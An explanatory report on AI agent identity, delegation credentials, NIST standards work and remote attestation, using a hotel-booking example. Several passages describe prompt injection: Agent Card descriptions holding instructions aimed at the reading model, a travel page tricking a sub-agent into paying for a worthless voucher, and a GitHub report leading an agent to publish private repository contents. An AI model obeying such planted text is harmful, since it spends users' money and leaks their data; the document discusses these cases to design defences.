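An ID in this proposal consists of an identifier (a unique string) and attributes (any useful facts about the instance). For companies that run AI systems for others, Chan and colleagues tentatively suggested three attributes: the system card (the developer's published description of the system and its tests), a database of incidents, and the IDs of any instances that created this one or that it created. They compared the ID to an aircraft's tail number, which can be used to look up the aircraft's maintenance and incident history.

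Chan and colleagues give the example of a user who tells an agent to make scam phone calls. The agent starts sub-agents at several companies, and the telephone service stores each sub-agent's ID with its calls. The police can follow the links from any one call back to the first agent and its user. They admit that the police could also trace network addresses, so the IDs might only save time.

They wanted governments and services to require IDs only where an agent can do a lot of harm, such as when it makes large payments or contacts people. Agents without an ID should keep their access to services, perhaps with a limit on how many requests they can make.

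Chan and colleagues also described several weaknesses of IDs. People who run agents on their own computers have no company to issue an ID. Attributes go out of date. As of April 2024, for example, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating its system card. If IDs come without proof, investigators may blame an innocent user for an impostor's actions.

*AICID* (2026), an early-stage registry for AI systems that contribute to scientific papers, also lacks this proof. It gives each system a permanent number and a public page that names its base model and human operator. The minimum record doesn't include a public key, so a journal can look up the number but can't tell from the record whether the submitter has any right to it.

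### What an Agent Card contains

The Agent Card, already in wide use, is a simpler way to introduce an agent. It is part of Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol Google published in April 2025 for agents that delegate work to one another. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes the card as a text file that an agent's owner publishes at a fixed place on the agent's domain, where any agent that knows the domain can find it.

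According to specification.website's *A2A agent cards*, a card must include the agent's name, description and version, the addresses where it accepts messages, the features it supports, its input and output formats, and its skills. The provider's name, the login methods and signatures are optional.

Suppose the hotel now has an agent that takes reservations. Its card might give the name "Harbour Hotel Reservations", a skill called "book a room" and an address for requests. The hotel writes all of this itself, and an impostor could publish a card with the same name and skill but a different address.

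The protocol's current version is 1.0, which its maintainers froze on 12 March 2026. The project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, on 17 August. MuleSoft's *A2A Connector Release Notes* still listed version 1.0.0 for a software update on 2 November.

### Signed and unsigned cards

A card's owner can sign it in three steps:

1. The software puts the card into a standard form, with the fields in a fixed order and no unnecessary spaces, so that the same card always produces the same bytes.
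2. It signs those bytes with the owner's private key and adds the signature to the card, with the key's name and the place to find its public half.
3. The reader's software sets the signature aside, puts the rest into the same standard form, fetches the public key and checks the signature.

An unsigned card is still some evidence if the booking agent fetches it directly from the hotel's domain, because the website's ordinary certificate shows which domain sent it. But the booking agent can't tell whether somebody broke into the web server and changed the card. If the card came from a catalogue, the agent can't tell whether the hotel wrote it.

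AG2's *Card Signing*, a guide to a toolkit for building agents, explains that someone who alters a card can redirect requests to another machine, drop a login requirement or advertise abilities the agent doesn't have. Ghumare cites two cases from the security company Palo Alto Networks. In one, a card copies a trusted card but changes the address. In the other, a card's descriptions contain instructions aimed at the model that reads them. A signature exposes the copied card if the card's reader knows which key to expect, but it doesn't help when the signer wrote the harmful instructions.

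In AG2's toolkit, signing and checking are separate options, so an owner may sign a card whose signature no reader checks. Otsuka and colleagues rate A2A only a partial solution to agent identity, partly because its signatures protect only the card's integrity. Ghumare agrees that signing "does not fix identity", since the reader still has to decide whether to deal with the organisation behind the key. A2A has no standard registry to help with that decision.

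### A stranger asks for a room

The booking agent has now found the hotel's card and sends a message to the hotel's agent, which has never dealt with it before. Suppose the hotel lets each new agent hold one room for a day without a deposit. This is convenient for real customers, but someone with a thousand agent names could hold every room. Using many false identities like this is called a Sybil attack. Three designs published in 2026 would let the hotel check the booking agent's name, and they differ in how well they would protect its rooms.

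### A name tied to a security chip

*Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) proposes a registry modelled on the one for internet domain names. A governance authority would set the rules, registry operators would keep the databases, and competing registrars would enrol agents. The strongest identities depend on a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip found in many computers. The chip contains a manufacturer-certified key that is supposed to be impossible to copy out.

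1. The booking agent's software sends the chip's certificate to a registrar.
2. The registrar checks the manufacturer's signature and asks the registry whether the chip already belongs to another agent.
3. The registrar sends a secret that only this chip can decrypt. When the agent returns the secret, it receives a permanent number.
4. Before contacting the hotel, the agent proves to the registrar that it still has the chip. It gets a token made out to the hotel, which should be valid for about five minutes at most.
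5. The hotel's agent checks the registrar's signature on the token and makes the booking agent prove that it holds the key named there.

The hotel learns that this is the agent with a particular number, and it can look up how that agent has behaved if somebody keeps such records. It may not learn who owns the agent, because providing a human operator's contact address is optional.

Accredited registrars would issue names in a shared global namespace, but the namespace can't open until someone sets up the governance authority. For now, any organisation with a domain can issue names under that domain. Nobody can revoke an identity, which Drake compares to a birth certificate, but a registrar can disable a stolen chip, and a site can stop accepting a registrar's tokens.

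A chip can only ever support one identity in each namespace, which limits mass creation because a thousand chip-backed names in one namespace would require a thousand chips. Drake thinks this would make large-scale fraud uneconomic. It would make fraud more expensive, but a well-funded group could still buy the chips. The same chip can also get a name in every other namespace, and detecting this relies mainly on the central bodies that don't exist yet.

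Drake also admits agents without special hardware, at the lowest level of trust. The suggested starting limit is 20 enrolments an hour from one network address, which still allows a thousand names in 50 hours. The hotel could refuse free holds to these agents, but it would also be refusing honest agents that run in cloud services without access to a chip.

The chip rule also causes problems for honest owners. A company running fifty different agents on one server could give only one of them a chip-backed name in each namespace. Someone who buys a used computer couldn't enrol its chip under a new name, because the old agent's record stays with the chip. If an agent's only chip fails, the agent loses its identity for good.

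### A name made from the agent's own key

Duda, Korczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Certifying Identity and Capability-Based Delegation for Autonomous AI Agents*, need no registrar. The agent creates a pair of keys and calculates its name from the public one:

name = context + base32(RIPEMD-160(SHA-256(public key)))

SHA-256 and RIPEMD-160 are hash functions, which reduce data of any length to a short fingerprint. Base32 encodes the 160-bit result as 32 letters and digits. The context is a prefix that indicates the type of key. An impostor can copy the name but can't feasibly find another key that produces it.

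The travel company lists the name and the public key in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of domain names, with signatures that protect the entry. The two companies also agree beforehand on what the booking agent may do. When the booking agent contacts the hotel, it signs its message, and the hotel's agent looks up the key and checks the signature. The hotel learns that this agent is listed under the travel company's domain.

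Any agent can create its own name, and a domain owner vouches for the agent by listing that name. To revoke the name, the travel company deletes the entry. Duda and colleagues also describe a version that stores the records in a peer-to-peer network, where each agent signs its own entry and sets an expiry date. A thief with the agent's key could renew that entry, so the hotel would have to rely on whoever else had endorsed the agent. In both versions the name comes from the key, so an agent that replaces a stolen key also needs a new name.

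Nothing limits the number of names, and an ordinary computer can make thousands in seconds. Duda and colleagues don't expect individual agents to build long-term reputations, because trust belongs to the companies that run them. The hotel should therefore count free rooms by company, and give a thousand agents from one travel company the allowance of a single customer. This works well for companies the hotel knows, but less well for unknown domains, since a fraudster can register more of them fairly cheaply.

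### A name on a blockchain

*AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses decentralised identifiers (DIDs), a standard form of name that its owner creates without asking a central authority. Each DID leads to a document with the owner's public keys. AgentDID records the DIDs on Ethereum, a blockchain (a database that many independent computers maintain together).

The agent's owner, called the controller, keeps an administrative key for changing the document, and the agent has a separate key for everyday signing. If a thief steals the agent's key, the controller can replace it and keep the name, which isn't possible in Duda and colleagues' design.

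The agent also collects verifiable credentials, which are signed statements from an issuer that has checked something about it, such as which tools it can use. The hotel then checks the booking agent as follows:

1. The hotel's agent sends a random number.
2. The booking agent signs a reply containing that number and its credentials. Nobody can reuse an old reply, because the number would be wrong.
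3. The hotel's agent looks up the name on the blockchain and uses the key it finds to check the signature.
4. It checks that each credential is about this agent, hasn't expired and has a valid signature from an issuer on the hotel's own list.

The hotel's agent can then set a small test task and compare fingerprints of the conversation so far to check that both sides have the same record.

Anyone can create a name here too, but only issuers can grant credentials. The paper's subtitle calls this "trustless", although the hotel has to trust its list of issuers, and the security proof assumes that issuers do their job correctly. Xu and colleagues don't explain how a hotel would compile a good list. The checks also don't include a list of withdrawn credentials, so a credential issued by mistake stays valid until it expires.

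Xu and colleagues measured the system on an Ethereum test network. Registering a name took 15.37 seconds on average over 100 attempts and would have cost an estimated $0.88 at the main network's prices. Checking the name and credentials took about 6.5 seconds, most of it spent waiting for the blockchain. The whole exchange took about 13.5 seconds, whether one pair of agents or 50 pairs ran it at once.

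That is fast enough for a hotel booking, but slow for an agent that contacts a dozen services in one task. The hotel could store the result of a lookup, but then it might accept a key that the controller had since replaced. Fifty pairs is also a small test for a paper about managing millions of agents.

A thousand names at $0.88 each would cost about $880, so the registration fee alone wouldn't protect the hotel. In *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) assume that attackers can register valid DIDs and copy models at negligible cost. They want to tie every agent to an accountable human. In AgentDID, an issuer could protect the hotel by giving each company only one credential. The hotel would then count credentials instead of names.

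### What is in use

Agent Cards are the only one of these designs in widespread use. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reported in April that more than 150 organisations supported the protocol and that some used it in production. Microsoft's *A2A v1 Is Here* (2026) announced support for version 1.0 the same month. These figures don't show how many owners sign their cards or how many readers check them.

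| Design | Status in December 2026 | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Card, A2A 1.0 | Deployed | Over 150 supporting organisations by April |
| Drake's registry | Individual Internet-Draft; the May version expired on 24 November | A trial service linked to its author, with just over 20 test identities |
| Duda and colleagues' key-based names | Individual Internet-Draft, valid until 28 December | None described |
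| AgentDID | Research prototype | Tests with up to 50 pairs of agents |
| *AICID* | Alpha version | A working prototype for scientific authors |

### Would compulsory names mean surveillance?

If every agent had to show a lasting name, services could compare their records and learn where a person travels, what they buy and which illnesses they ask about. Private pilots made a similar complaint about fixed aircraft addresses, but a personal agent reveals far more than a route. Chan and colleagues compare the risk to cookies, the small files that let companies follow people between websites. They also warn that a government could force a company to reveal who is behind an ID, and that services might use IDs to rank people and unfairly refuse some of them.

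The danger would be greater if the issuer also had to certify that each agent was safe. The issuer might then need to see the agent's instructions and memory, including anything the user had told the agent in confidence. In a country without independent courts, such an issuer could easily become part of the security services.

A list of the clinics that someone's agent has contacted is private information about that person, whatever rights the agent has. Drake overlooks the person using the agent when rejecting the privacy objection for agents, arguing that machines, unlike people, don't need pseudonyms to protect their dignity and free speech.

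When a registrar issues a token, it can see which service the agent is going to, because the token has to name that service. This is true even though Drake tries to limit what registrars can learn and states that a registrar doesn't know which services an agent uses. The requirement to delete logs of this within 24 hours reduces the risk if registrars obey it.

One reply to the objection is to require names only for agents that businesses and governments run. Companies already register with the state and submit to inspections, so a lasting name for the travel company's agent would reveal little private information. A guest's own agent could book a room without one. But this rule would not cover the scam caller in Chan and colleagues' example, who was a private user, and a dishonest company could pass off its agents as personal ones.

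Chan and colleagues' rule, which depends on what the agent is doing, would cover both cases. It would also reduce privacy less than it first appears, because banks already have to check customers' identities for some transactions, and a telephone company could keep a caller's ID on file and release it only under a court order. The most reasonable requirement would therefore cover business agents, large payments and calls to strangers, and let personal agents read and compare websites without giving a name.

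Another reply is to use credentials that prove a fact without giving a name, which Drake's system allows through selective disclosure. The issuer signs a separate fingerprint of each fact, and the agent reveals only the facts it chooses. The hotel calculates the fingerprint of each fact it receives and checks that the issuer signed it. The booking agent could prove that it has a security chip without giving its number.

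Two services that receive the same credential can match its fingerprints and signature and tell that they dealt with the same agent, so the agent would need a fresh credential for each visit. The hotel also couldn't enforce its limit of one free room, because a thousand requests that prove only "has a security chip" could all come from one agent. An issuer could solve both problems by giving the agent a different lasting name for each service. The hotel could then count its own visitors but couldn't match them with an airline's. The issuer would still know which names belonged together, so the guest would have to trust it not to tell anyone.

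## Credentials for acting on someone's behalf

Suppose the hotel has looked up the travel company's booking agent in a registry and checked its signature. The hotel now knows which agent is calling, but not whose money the agent may spend. The agent might use the same name and key to book rooms for two customers a second apart. The customers have agreed to different things, and one of them may have cancelled since.

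Some agents serve several people at once. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains the OpenID login standards, describes one in its *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026). The agent works for a chat channel of twelve people with different permissions. If one member asks for a file that only some of the others may open, it is unclear whose permissions apply, and the Foundation says current frameworks have no way to express the answer.

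The hotel therefore needs evidence of delegation, in which a person or system gives an agent limited authority to act on their behalf. The evidence has to originate with the customer, because the agent's claim to work for her is not proof.

### A booking with three signatures

In an invented example, Anna wants a weekend in Hamburg and lets a booking agent spend up to $500 within an hour. The agent passes $200 of that authority to a sub-agent that will find a hotel room.

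1. At 14:00 Anna approves the plan on her phone, which signs a credential with her private key. The credential names the booking agent's public key and sets the limits.
2. At 14:10 the booking agent writes a narrower credential for the sub-agent, signs it with its own private key and attaches Anna's.
3. At 14:20 the sub-agent finds a room for $180. It signs a booking request with its own key and sends it to the hotel along with both credentials. The request includes a random number that the hotel has just issued, to prevent replay.

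| | $500 credential | $200 credential | Booking request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed by | Anna | Booking agent | Sub-agent |
| Names | Booking agent's key | Sub-agent's key | The hotel and its random number |
| Permits | Travel bookings | Hotel rooms in Hamburg | One room for $180 |
| Expires | 15:00 | 14:40 | After one use |
| Further delegation | One step | None | None |

The hotel starts with the request and works back to Anna. It checks the request's signature with the key named in the $200 credential, and that credential's signature with the key named in the $500 credential. It compares the two credentials to make sure the booking agent passed on no more authority than it had. Then it checks Anna's signature on the $500 credential, for which it needs some reason to believe that the key is hers, such as a certificate from her bank. It also confirms that neither credential has expired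 or been cancelled, and that a $180 room is within the limits.

*AGENTCAP* (2026), a research design for controlling what agents may do, uses much the same procedure, but its chain starts with an organisation's policy software rather than a customer. A verifier must check every link each time and may not rely on an earlier result. If Anna cancels at 14:15, the sub-agent's authority ends too, even though nobody cancelled the $200 credential itself. This works only if the hotel can look up cancellations.

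If the booking agent wrote $600 into the sub-agent's credential, the credential's signature would still be valid, but the check against Anna's limit would fail. An AI model may well have chosen the sub-agent's limits. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that signed narrowing stops later steps from expanding permissions even when a model chooses them. The model can still choose badly, for instance by allowing $200 for a room that should cost $90, but it can't exceed the limits Anna signed.

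The chain of credentials does not track total spending. Suppose the booking agent issues three $200 credentials, for a hotel, a train and a concert. Each is within Anna's $500 limit, but together they permit $600. A single sub-agent could also book a $180 room at each of four hotels, because each hotel sees only its own booking. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) describes this gap in one proposed protocol, which sets a ceiling for each token but keeps no running balance. Something outside the credentials has to add up the total. In Anna's case, the obvious candidate is the bank, which sees every payment and could refuse any that takes the total above $500.

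### When everyone uses the same key

Anna could have avoided all this by giving the agent her password, and the travel company could have given all its agents one access key for the hotel's booking system. An access key is a long string of characters, and the service accepts requests from anyone who sends it. Someone who copied the company's key could make bookings at any time, from any computer, and the hotel's records would show the travel company as the customer. A thief who copied the two credentials from Anna's booking couldn't use them without the sub-agent's private key.

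Copies of keys are easy to find. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post, reports that people often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) reports that in 2025, malicious versions of Nx, a programming tool, collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines, partly by using the AI tools installed there to search for them. It also cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers that connect AI models to tools, which found that 53% of the servers relied on fixed keys or similar personal tokens.

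Sharing a login causes trouble even when nobody steals it. Members of the OpenID Foundation's group reported that private equity firms had let AI assistants read documents about planned mergers under a partner's login, and that insurers' agents had decided claims while logged in as human adjusters. The records attributed the agents' actions to those people, so an investigator could not tell from them whether an adjuster or an agent had wrongly refused a claim.

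Haste explains much of this, since identity teams told the group that they had days, not months, to connect an agent. But the suppliers share the blame, because direct access to most companies' AI models, including those of OpenAI and Anthropic, still required an access key when the group wrote in March 2026.

### What the existing standards prove

OAuth lets someone give an application limited access to an account without handing over the password. The application receives a token proving that the service's authorization server granted certain permissions. OpenID Connect builds on OAuth by adding a signed identity token, which proves that a particular user logged in with a particular provider. SPIFFE gives running programs short-lived cryptographic identities that prove which program is on the other end of a connection. As Otsuka and colleagues point out, SPIFFE doesn't show what the program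 will do next.

For Anna's booking, OpenID Connect could show that she had logged in, SPIFFE could show that the request came from the travel company's booking program, and OAuth could show that she had let that program spend money. An OAuth extension called token exchange can identify both parties in one token, with Anna as the "subject" and the agent as the "actor".

An ordinary OAuth token works for anyone who copies it, though it usually permits less than an access key and expires sooner. DPoP, an OAuth extension, ties the token to a private key, so a copy is useless without that key. On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse.

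Token exchange can also record a chain of actors, but *Bounded Agents* (2026), a paper on delegation between agents, stresses that recording the chain doesn't reduce the permissions passed along it. A token could correctly list Anna, the booking agent and the sub-agent while still letting the sub-agent spend the full $500. The standard lets the server that issues each token reduce the permissions, but doesn't require it to.

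### NIST's concept paper

In February 2026, NIST proposed adapting these standards to agents. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) outlines a project at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems from commercial products and publishes guides to them. Besides OAuth, OpenID Connect and SPIFFE, the paper lists the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which uses OAuth and is a common way to connect AI models to tools.

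The project would cover agents inside organisations, where the owner can see and control both the agent and the systems it uses. Examples include agents that manage staff calendars, analyse security data or help release software. Booth and colleagues leave external agents from untrusted sources to possible later stages, so the project would not at first directly help a hotel contacted by a stranger's agent.

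Much of the paper consists of questions. Should an agent keep one identity or get a new one for each task? How can an organisation give an agent only the permissions it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will do? How can an agent prove that it is authorised to take a specific action, and how can a record link that action to a person's approval? Booth and colleagues also ask whether a user may see everything an agent has pieced together, because an answer drawn from several sources can reveal more than any one of them. Finally, they ask how to prevent prompt injection and how to limit the damage when it happens.

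Comments closed on 2 April. NIST received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), which announces a NIST talk on 10 November. NIST has since published a summary of the responses on an online resource hub and now takes feedback continuously, according to NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. (The page uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the concept paper used "AI".) The talk announcement still described the project as planned.

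NIST's fullest public response so far is the August post, which concludes that organisations can already issue short-lived tokens with narrow permissions that work at only one service. NIST regards consumers' agents as harder, because a business has little control over a customer's agent and may mistake it for the customer, especially if the customer has shared a password. It warns that people will keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is also the easy one. A second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed on 27 October.

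Another part of NIST, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has run a wider AI Agent Standards Initiative since February. It had also asked the public about agent security in general. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement that established security principles still apply but need adapting for agents. Similarly, the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) finds that commenters considered NIST's digital identity guidelines an incomplete foundation.

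### Gaps between organisations and along the chain

The OpenID Foundation's comments responded to this wider request, not to the concept paper (*OIDF responds to NIST on AI agent security*). They are still relevant to the concept paper because they concentrate on the cases it postpones. In one example, a customer's personal assistant contacts a shop's service agent, which contacts a delivery company's agent. Each of the three organisations involved has to decide whether to trust credentials that another one issued.

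The OpenID Foundation argues that many of the risks lie in deciding whom to trust rather than in token formats or encryption strength. Companies often keep lists of approved partners by hand and exchange keys one at a time, which becomes unworkable as the number of partners grows. The Foundation recommends shared trust anchors and signed descriptions of who may issue which credentials. It has an interest in this diagnosis because it offers its own standard, OpenID Federation, as one solution. But the problem exists whichever standard is used, and aviation has it too, since someone must decide which countries' certificates an aircraft should accept.

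Information can also be lost as a request passes between agents. In the Foundation's example, a person's request goes through several agents, and the last service may see only "Agent D". *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes how this happens. An agent summarises the user's task and gives part of it to a sub-agent, which then calls a tool with a credential that identifies the software it runs on but not the user. Transaction Tokens, a draft extension to OAuth, would carry the missing information from step to step, but the Foundation found in March that few systems had adopted them.

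In their April 2026 survey, Otsuka and colleagues rate OAuth "partial" because it handles one step of delegation well but not a chain. They call NIST's concept paper "directional", meaning that its ideas are sound but it doesn't explain how to implement them. That description is fair, but it is hardly a serious criticism, since the paper was meant to ask questions.

They also list five gaps in agent identity, including accountability in long chains, and conclude that more engineering alone won't close them. For chains this seems too pessimistic. Using signatures to narrow authority at each step takes only ordinary cryptography, and several designs from 2026 do it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* finds that early proposals agree on the essentials: keep the whole chain, narrow the authority at each step, tie it to one task and leave evidence for auditors. It calls this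 a shared intuition among a few sources, not yet a settled consensus.

Otsuka and colleagues make a stronger case for another gap, verifying intent. Software can easily check a booking against "a hotel room in Hamburg for up to $200", but not against "somewhere pleasant near the conference". Anna may approve a description detailed enough for software without understanding it. Otsuka and colleagues also found no country with a liability framework for autonomous agents. If the sub-agent books the wrong weekend, the credentials show who authorized what but don't determine who pays for the mistake.

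### The Agent Authenticator

The *Agent Authenticator* (November 2026), by the independent researcher Harish Santhanalakshmi Ganesan, proposes binding an agent's credentials to a person and to a piece of hardware. It borrows from passkeys, which replace passwords with a separate private key for each website. The browser determines which site a key works for, so a fake site can't obtain a usable login. An agent can't use a passkey on its own because each login needs a human gesture, such as a fingerprint.

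Ganesan treats the agent as untrusted and puts its keys in a separate program, the authenticator, which stores them in secure hardware.

1. The authenticator creates a key for one agent at one service. The user reads a plain-language mandate, which lists what the agent may do, which actions need fresh approval and when the mandate expires, and signs it with a passkey.
2. When the agent wants to act, it asks the authenticator to sign. The software that runs the agent takes the service's address from the live connection, so a misled model can't redirect the signature to another site.
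3. If the action needs approval, the authenticator sends a summary to the user's phone. The approval covers that action only.
4. The service checks the signature, the mandate and any approval, then issues a short-lived token tied to the agent's key.

An agent may delegate only if its mandate allows it, and the new mandate can't add services or actions or extend the expiry time. The authenticator also signs a record of every action it allowed or refused.

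Ganesan hasn't built a full version of the design and reports no measurements of its speed, ease of use or security. Instead, he judged how it would have fared in five real incidents, and concluded that it would have blocked three and contained two. These verdicts are weak evidence because the design addresses problems that he derived from the same incidents. The "blocked" verdicts also depend on the services involved having adopted the design. In the Nx case, he reasons that there would have been no credentials on disk to steal, but a developer who still used older services might well have had some.

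The design seems to suit a developer whose agent uses the same few services every day better than it suits Anna. Each service has to register the agent's key and link it to the user's account there, and Anna has no account at most of the hotels her agent might consider. Ganesan acknowledges that most desktop systems can't reliably prove which program requested a signature, so malicious software with administrator rights could defeat the check. He also expects that frequent approval requests could tire people, and wants studies of whether people read the requests.

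### When an authorized agent is misled

Suppose a stranger writes on a travel page that Hamburg's hotels now sell rooms only through a certain agency. The sub-agent reads this, believes it, and pays the agency $195 for a worthless voucher. Anna authorized the booking agent, the booking agent authorized the sub-agent, and the price is within the limit, so every signature is valid even though the instruction is wrong. Similarly, an airliner with a working transponder can broadcast a false position if its navigation receiver has accepted one.

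This has already happened with valid credentials. In one 2025 incident that Ganesan describes, someone posted a malicious report in a public repository on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. An agent read the report and copied material from its user's private repositories into a public page. The attacker didn't need to steal the agent's token, which covered every repository the user could reach.

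Narrow credentials limit the damage an attacker can do. Ganesan expects his design would have contained the GitHub attack, because the mandate would have named the repositories the agent could use. The agent could still have misused those repositories. Anna can lose at most $200, or $500 if the stranger misleads the booking agent itself, as long as the bank keeps count. If she had shared her bank password, she could have lost everything in the account.

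Permissions that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. *Bounded Agents* gives the example of a token that lets an agent read documents and send email, with nothing to stop the agent from emailing a confidential document to an outsider. It proposes software that tracks what the agent has done in a session and blocks forbidden combinations of actions. Under such a rule, the GitHub agent could have lost its right to publish as soon as it opened a private repository. The rule would also block some legitimate work, so an owner would have to choose the forbidden combinations carefully.

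If an intermediary holds the service credentials, a misled agent has no key to give away, but it can still ask the intermediary to do anything the agent's permissions allow. The OpenID Foundation therefore also wants owners to be able to cut off one agent immediately without closing the human user's account.

Human approval can catch what fixed limits miss, but only if people read the requests carefully. NIST compares agents that ask too often with attackers who send login requests until the victim taps "allow". The Foundation prefers that people set rules in advance for which actions an agent may take and when it must stop and ask. The right balance depends on how often an agent would need to ask. An agent that takes a thousand actions in a session can't sensibly ask about each one, but Anna's agents make two or three purchases in an hour, and she can read that many messages. She might well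 notice an agency she had never heard of. If the page had instead misled the sub-agent about the room at a real hotel, the name, date and price on her phone would all look right.

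## Attestation of what an agent is running

Every credential behind Anna's hotel booking could be valid even if the booking agent was running on a different model from the one the travel company had tested. In the Internet-Draft *Use Cases and Properties for Integrating Remote Attestation with Secure Channel Protocols*, Mihalcea, Sardar and colleagues (2026) point out that ordinary web servers have the same problem, since a server that intruders have taken over still presents a valid certificate.

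The usual way to verify what an agent is running is remote attestation, in which a machine sends signed evidence to someone who can't inspect the machine directly. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), a paper on governing machine identities, argues that remote attestation addresses a gap that identity credentials alone can't close.

### How a machine proves what it runs

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), published by the IETF as RFC 9334, defines the standard vocabulary for attestation. The attester is the machine that produces the evidence. The verifier compares the evidence with approved values, and the relying party acts on the result. An endorser, normally the chip maker, vouches that the hardware measures and signs correctly.

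Suppose the travel company runs its booking agent on its own server with an open model, whose weights are stored in one large file. The hotel gives free holds only to agents whose software a testing firm has approved. The server is then the attester, the testing firm is the verifier, and the hotel is the relying party.

1. The server starts from a small program in memory that nobody can rewrite. That program computes a hash of the next piece of software before starting it, the next piece does the same for the one after, and so on up to the agent's program, its instructions and the model file. Engineers call these hashes measurements.
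2. The hotel sends the server a random number.
3. A protected part of the server's hardware signs the measurements and the random number with a private key that never leaves it.
4. The hotel passes the evidence to the testing firm, which checks the signature using the chip maker's certificate, makes sure the random number is the right one, and compares each hash with its approved list.
5. The testing firm signs a verdict, and the hotel decides what to do.

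Now suppose that on Monday night an employee replaces the model file with a smaller model to save money. With invented hashes, the evidence might look like this:

| | Approved value | Monday | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's program | 41c7… | 41c7… | 41c7… |
| Instructions | b20e… | b20e… | b20e… |
| Model file | 7d93… | 7d93… | e85a… |
| Signature | | valid | valid |
| Verdict | | accept | reject |

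The signature is valid on both days because the server and its key are genuine. Only the hash of the model file shows the change, and a one-byte edit to the file would have altered the hash just as much. The verdict doesn't distinguish sabotage from a routine update that the testing firm hasn't yet approved.

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, built a working proof-of-guardrail system for OpenClaw agents on Amazon's servers. It was meant to let users check that a developer ran an advertised guardrail, a program that screens an agent's messages for unsafe or false content. The guardrail ran in a trusted execution environment, an area of the machine that other software can't read or alter. When the researchers changed a line of the guardrail's code, the measurement failed to match in all 10 attempts. The signed evidence also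 included a hash of the user's request and the agent's answer, so a user could tie it to a particular reply. The check failed in all 100 attempts when the researchers altered the reply afterward, and also when they altered a byte of the evidence.

### What the evidence covers

Attestation is easiest for things that stay the same between measurement and use, such as program code, a stored model and the hardware's security settings. Messous, Morand and Liu (2026), in *Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposed standard fields for AI agents, including a hash of the model's weights and a list of the services the agent may call. Their Internet-Draft was valid until 27 August. Large models are harder to attest because they run mostly on graphics processors, outside the protected area of an ordinary processor. *PAL*M* (2026) extends attestation to systems that combine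 both kinds of chip.

A matching hash identifies a file but doesn't show how well the file does its job. One of the guardrails in Jin and colleagues' tests caught only 54% of the unsafe content, so a user could have perfect evidence that it ran and still receive harmful content. They warn developers not to advertise such evidence as proof of safety. A verifier also needs to know what it is approving. Otsuka and colleagues point out that a model card, the developer's published description of a model, contains nothing that would let anyone confirm that a deployed model is the one described.

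Text that the agent has read since it started is harder still. In the earlier example, a stranger's travel page persuades Anna's sub-agent to buy a worthless voucher. The program, instructions and model file are unchanged, and every measurement matches. Mihalcea and colleagues note that evidence shows a machine's state only at one moment, and that an agent's model, tools and prompts tend to change more often than the software underneath. They suggest asking for fresh evidence before an agent does anything with serious consequences. That would expose a tool added since the morning, but it wouldn't expose the travel page. The hotel could ask for a hash of everything the agent has read, but no one could approve it in advance, because each conversation is different. (AgentDID's comparison of two agents' records wouldn't help, because both records may include the stranger's text.)

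### When the model runs on someone else's servers

Many agents send each request to a model that a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic runs, so the travel company never receives the weights and can't hash them. Messous and colleagues would have the verifier rely on the provider's endorsement instead. Jin and colleagues' agents used GPT-5.1 through a remote service, so their evidence covered the program that called the model, and users had to trust the service for the rest. *AEX* (2026) proposes that a model service sign a record linking each request to its answer. This would show whether a middleman had altered either one, but the paper says it doesn't prove which weights produced the answer or that no hidden instructions were added.

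Middlemen have a reason to cheat, because they can charge for an expensive model and supply a cheap one. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, investigated unofficial resellers, which are popular where the official services are expensive or unavailable. They found 17 resellers, which researchers had used in 187 academic papers. They tested 24 of the models on offer from three resellers with a method that recognises a model from its answers to set questions. Eleven failed, and three more gave answers that differed substantially from the official model's. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered about 84% of a set of medical questions through Google's own service, but about 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues note that a low score alone doesn't prove substitution, since an unreliable service could also produce one.

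In *KBF*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) devised a test that requires only ordinary access to the official service and the reseller. They ask the official model for obscure numerical facts and keep the questions it answers the same way every time, even if the answer is wrong. Another model will often give a different number. They kept 224 questions for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and on a repeat run the official service changed its answers to three of them (1.3%).

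An honest reseller might be a little less consistent than that. The test therefore uses the highest rate that is still compatible with three mismatches at 99% confidence, which works out at about 4.4%, or ten questions. A reseller with k mismatches in n answers fails if

P(X ≥ k) < 0.05, where X follows a binomial distribution with n trials and probability 0.044

One reseller's Sonnet differed on 5.4% of the questions, or about 12, and passed. Another's differed on 13.4%, or about 30. At the assumed rate, an honest reseller's model would differ that often in fewer than one in a million tests.

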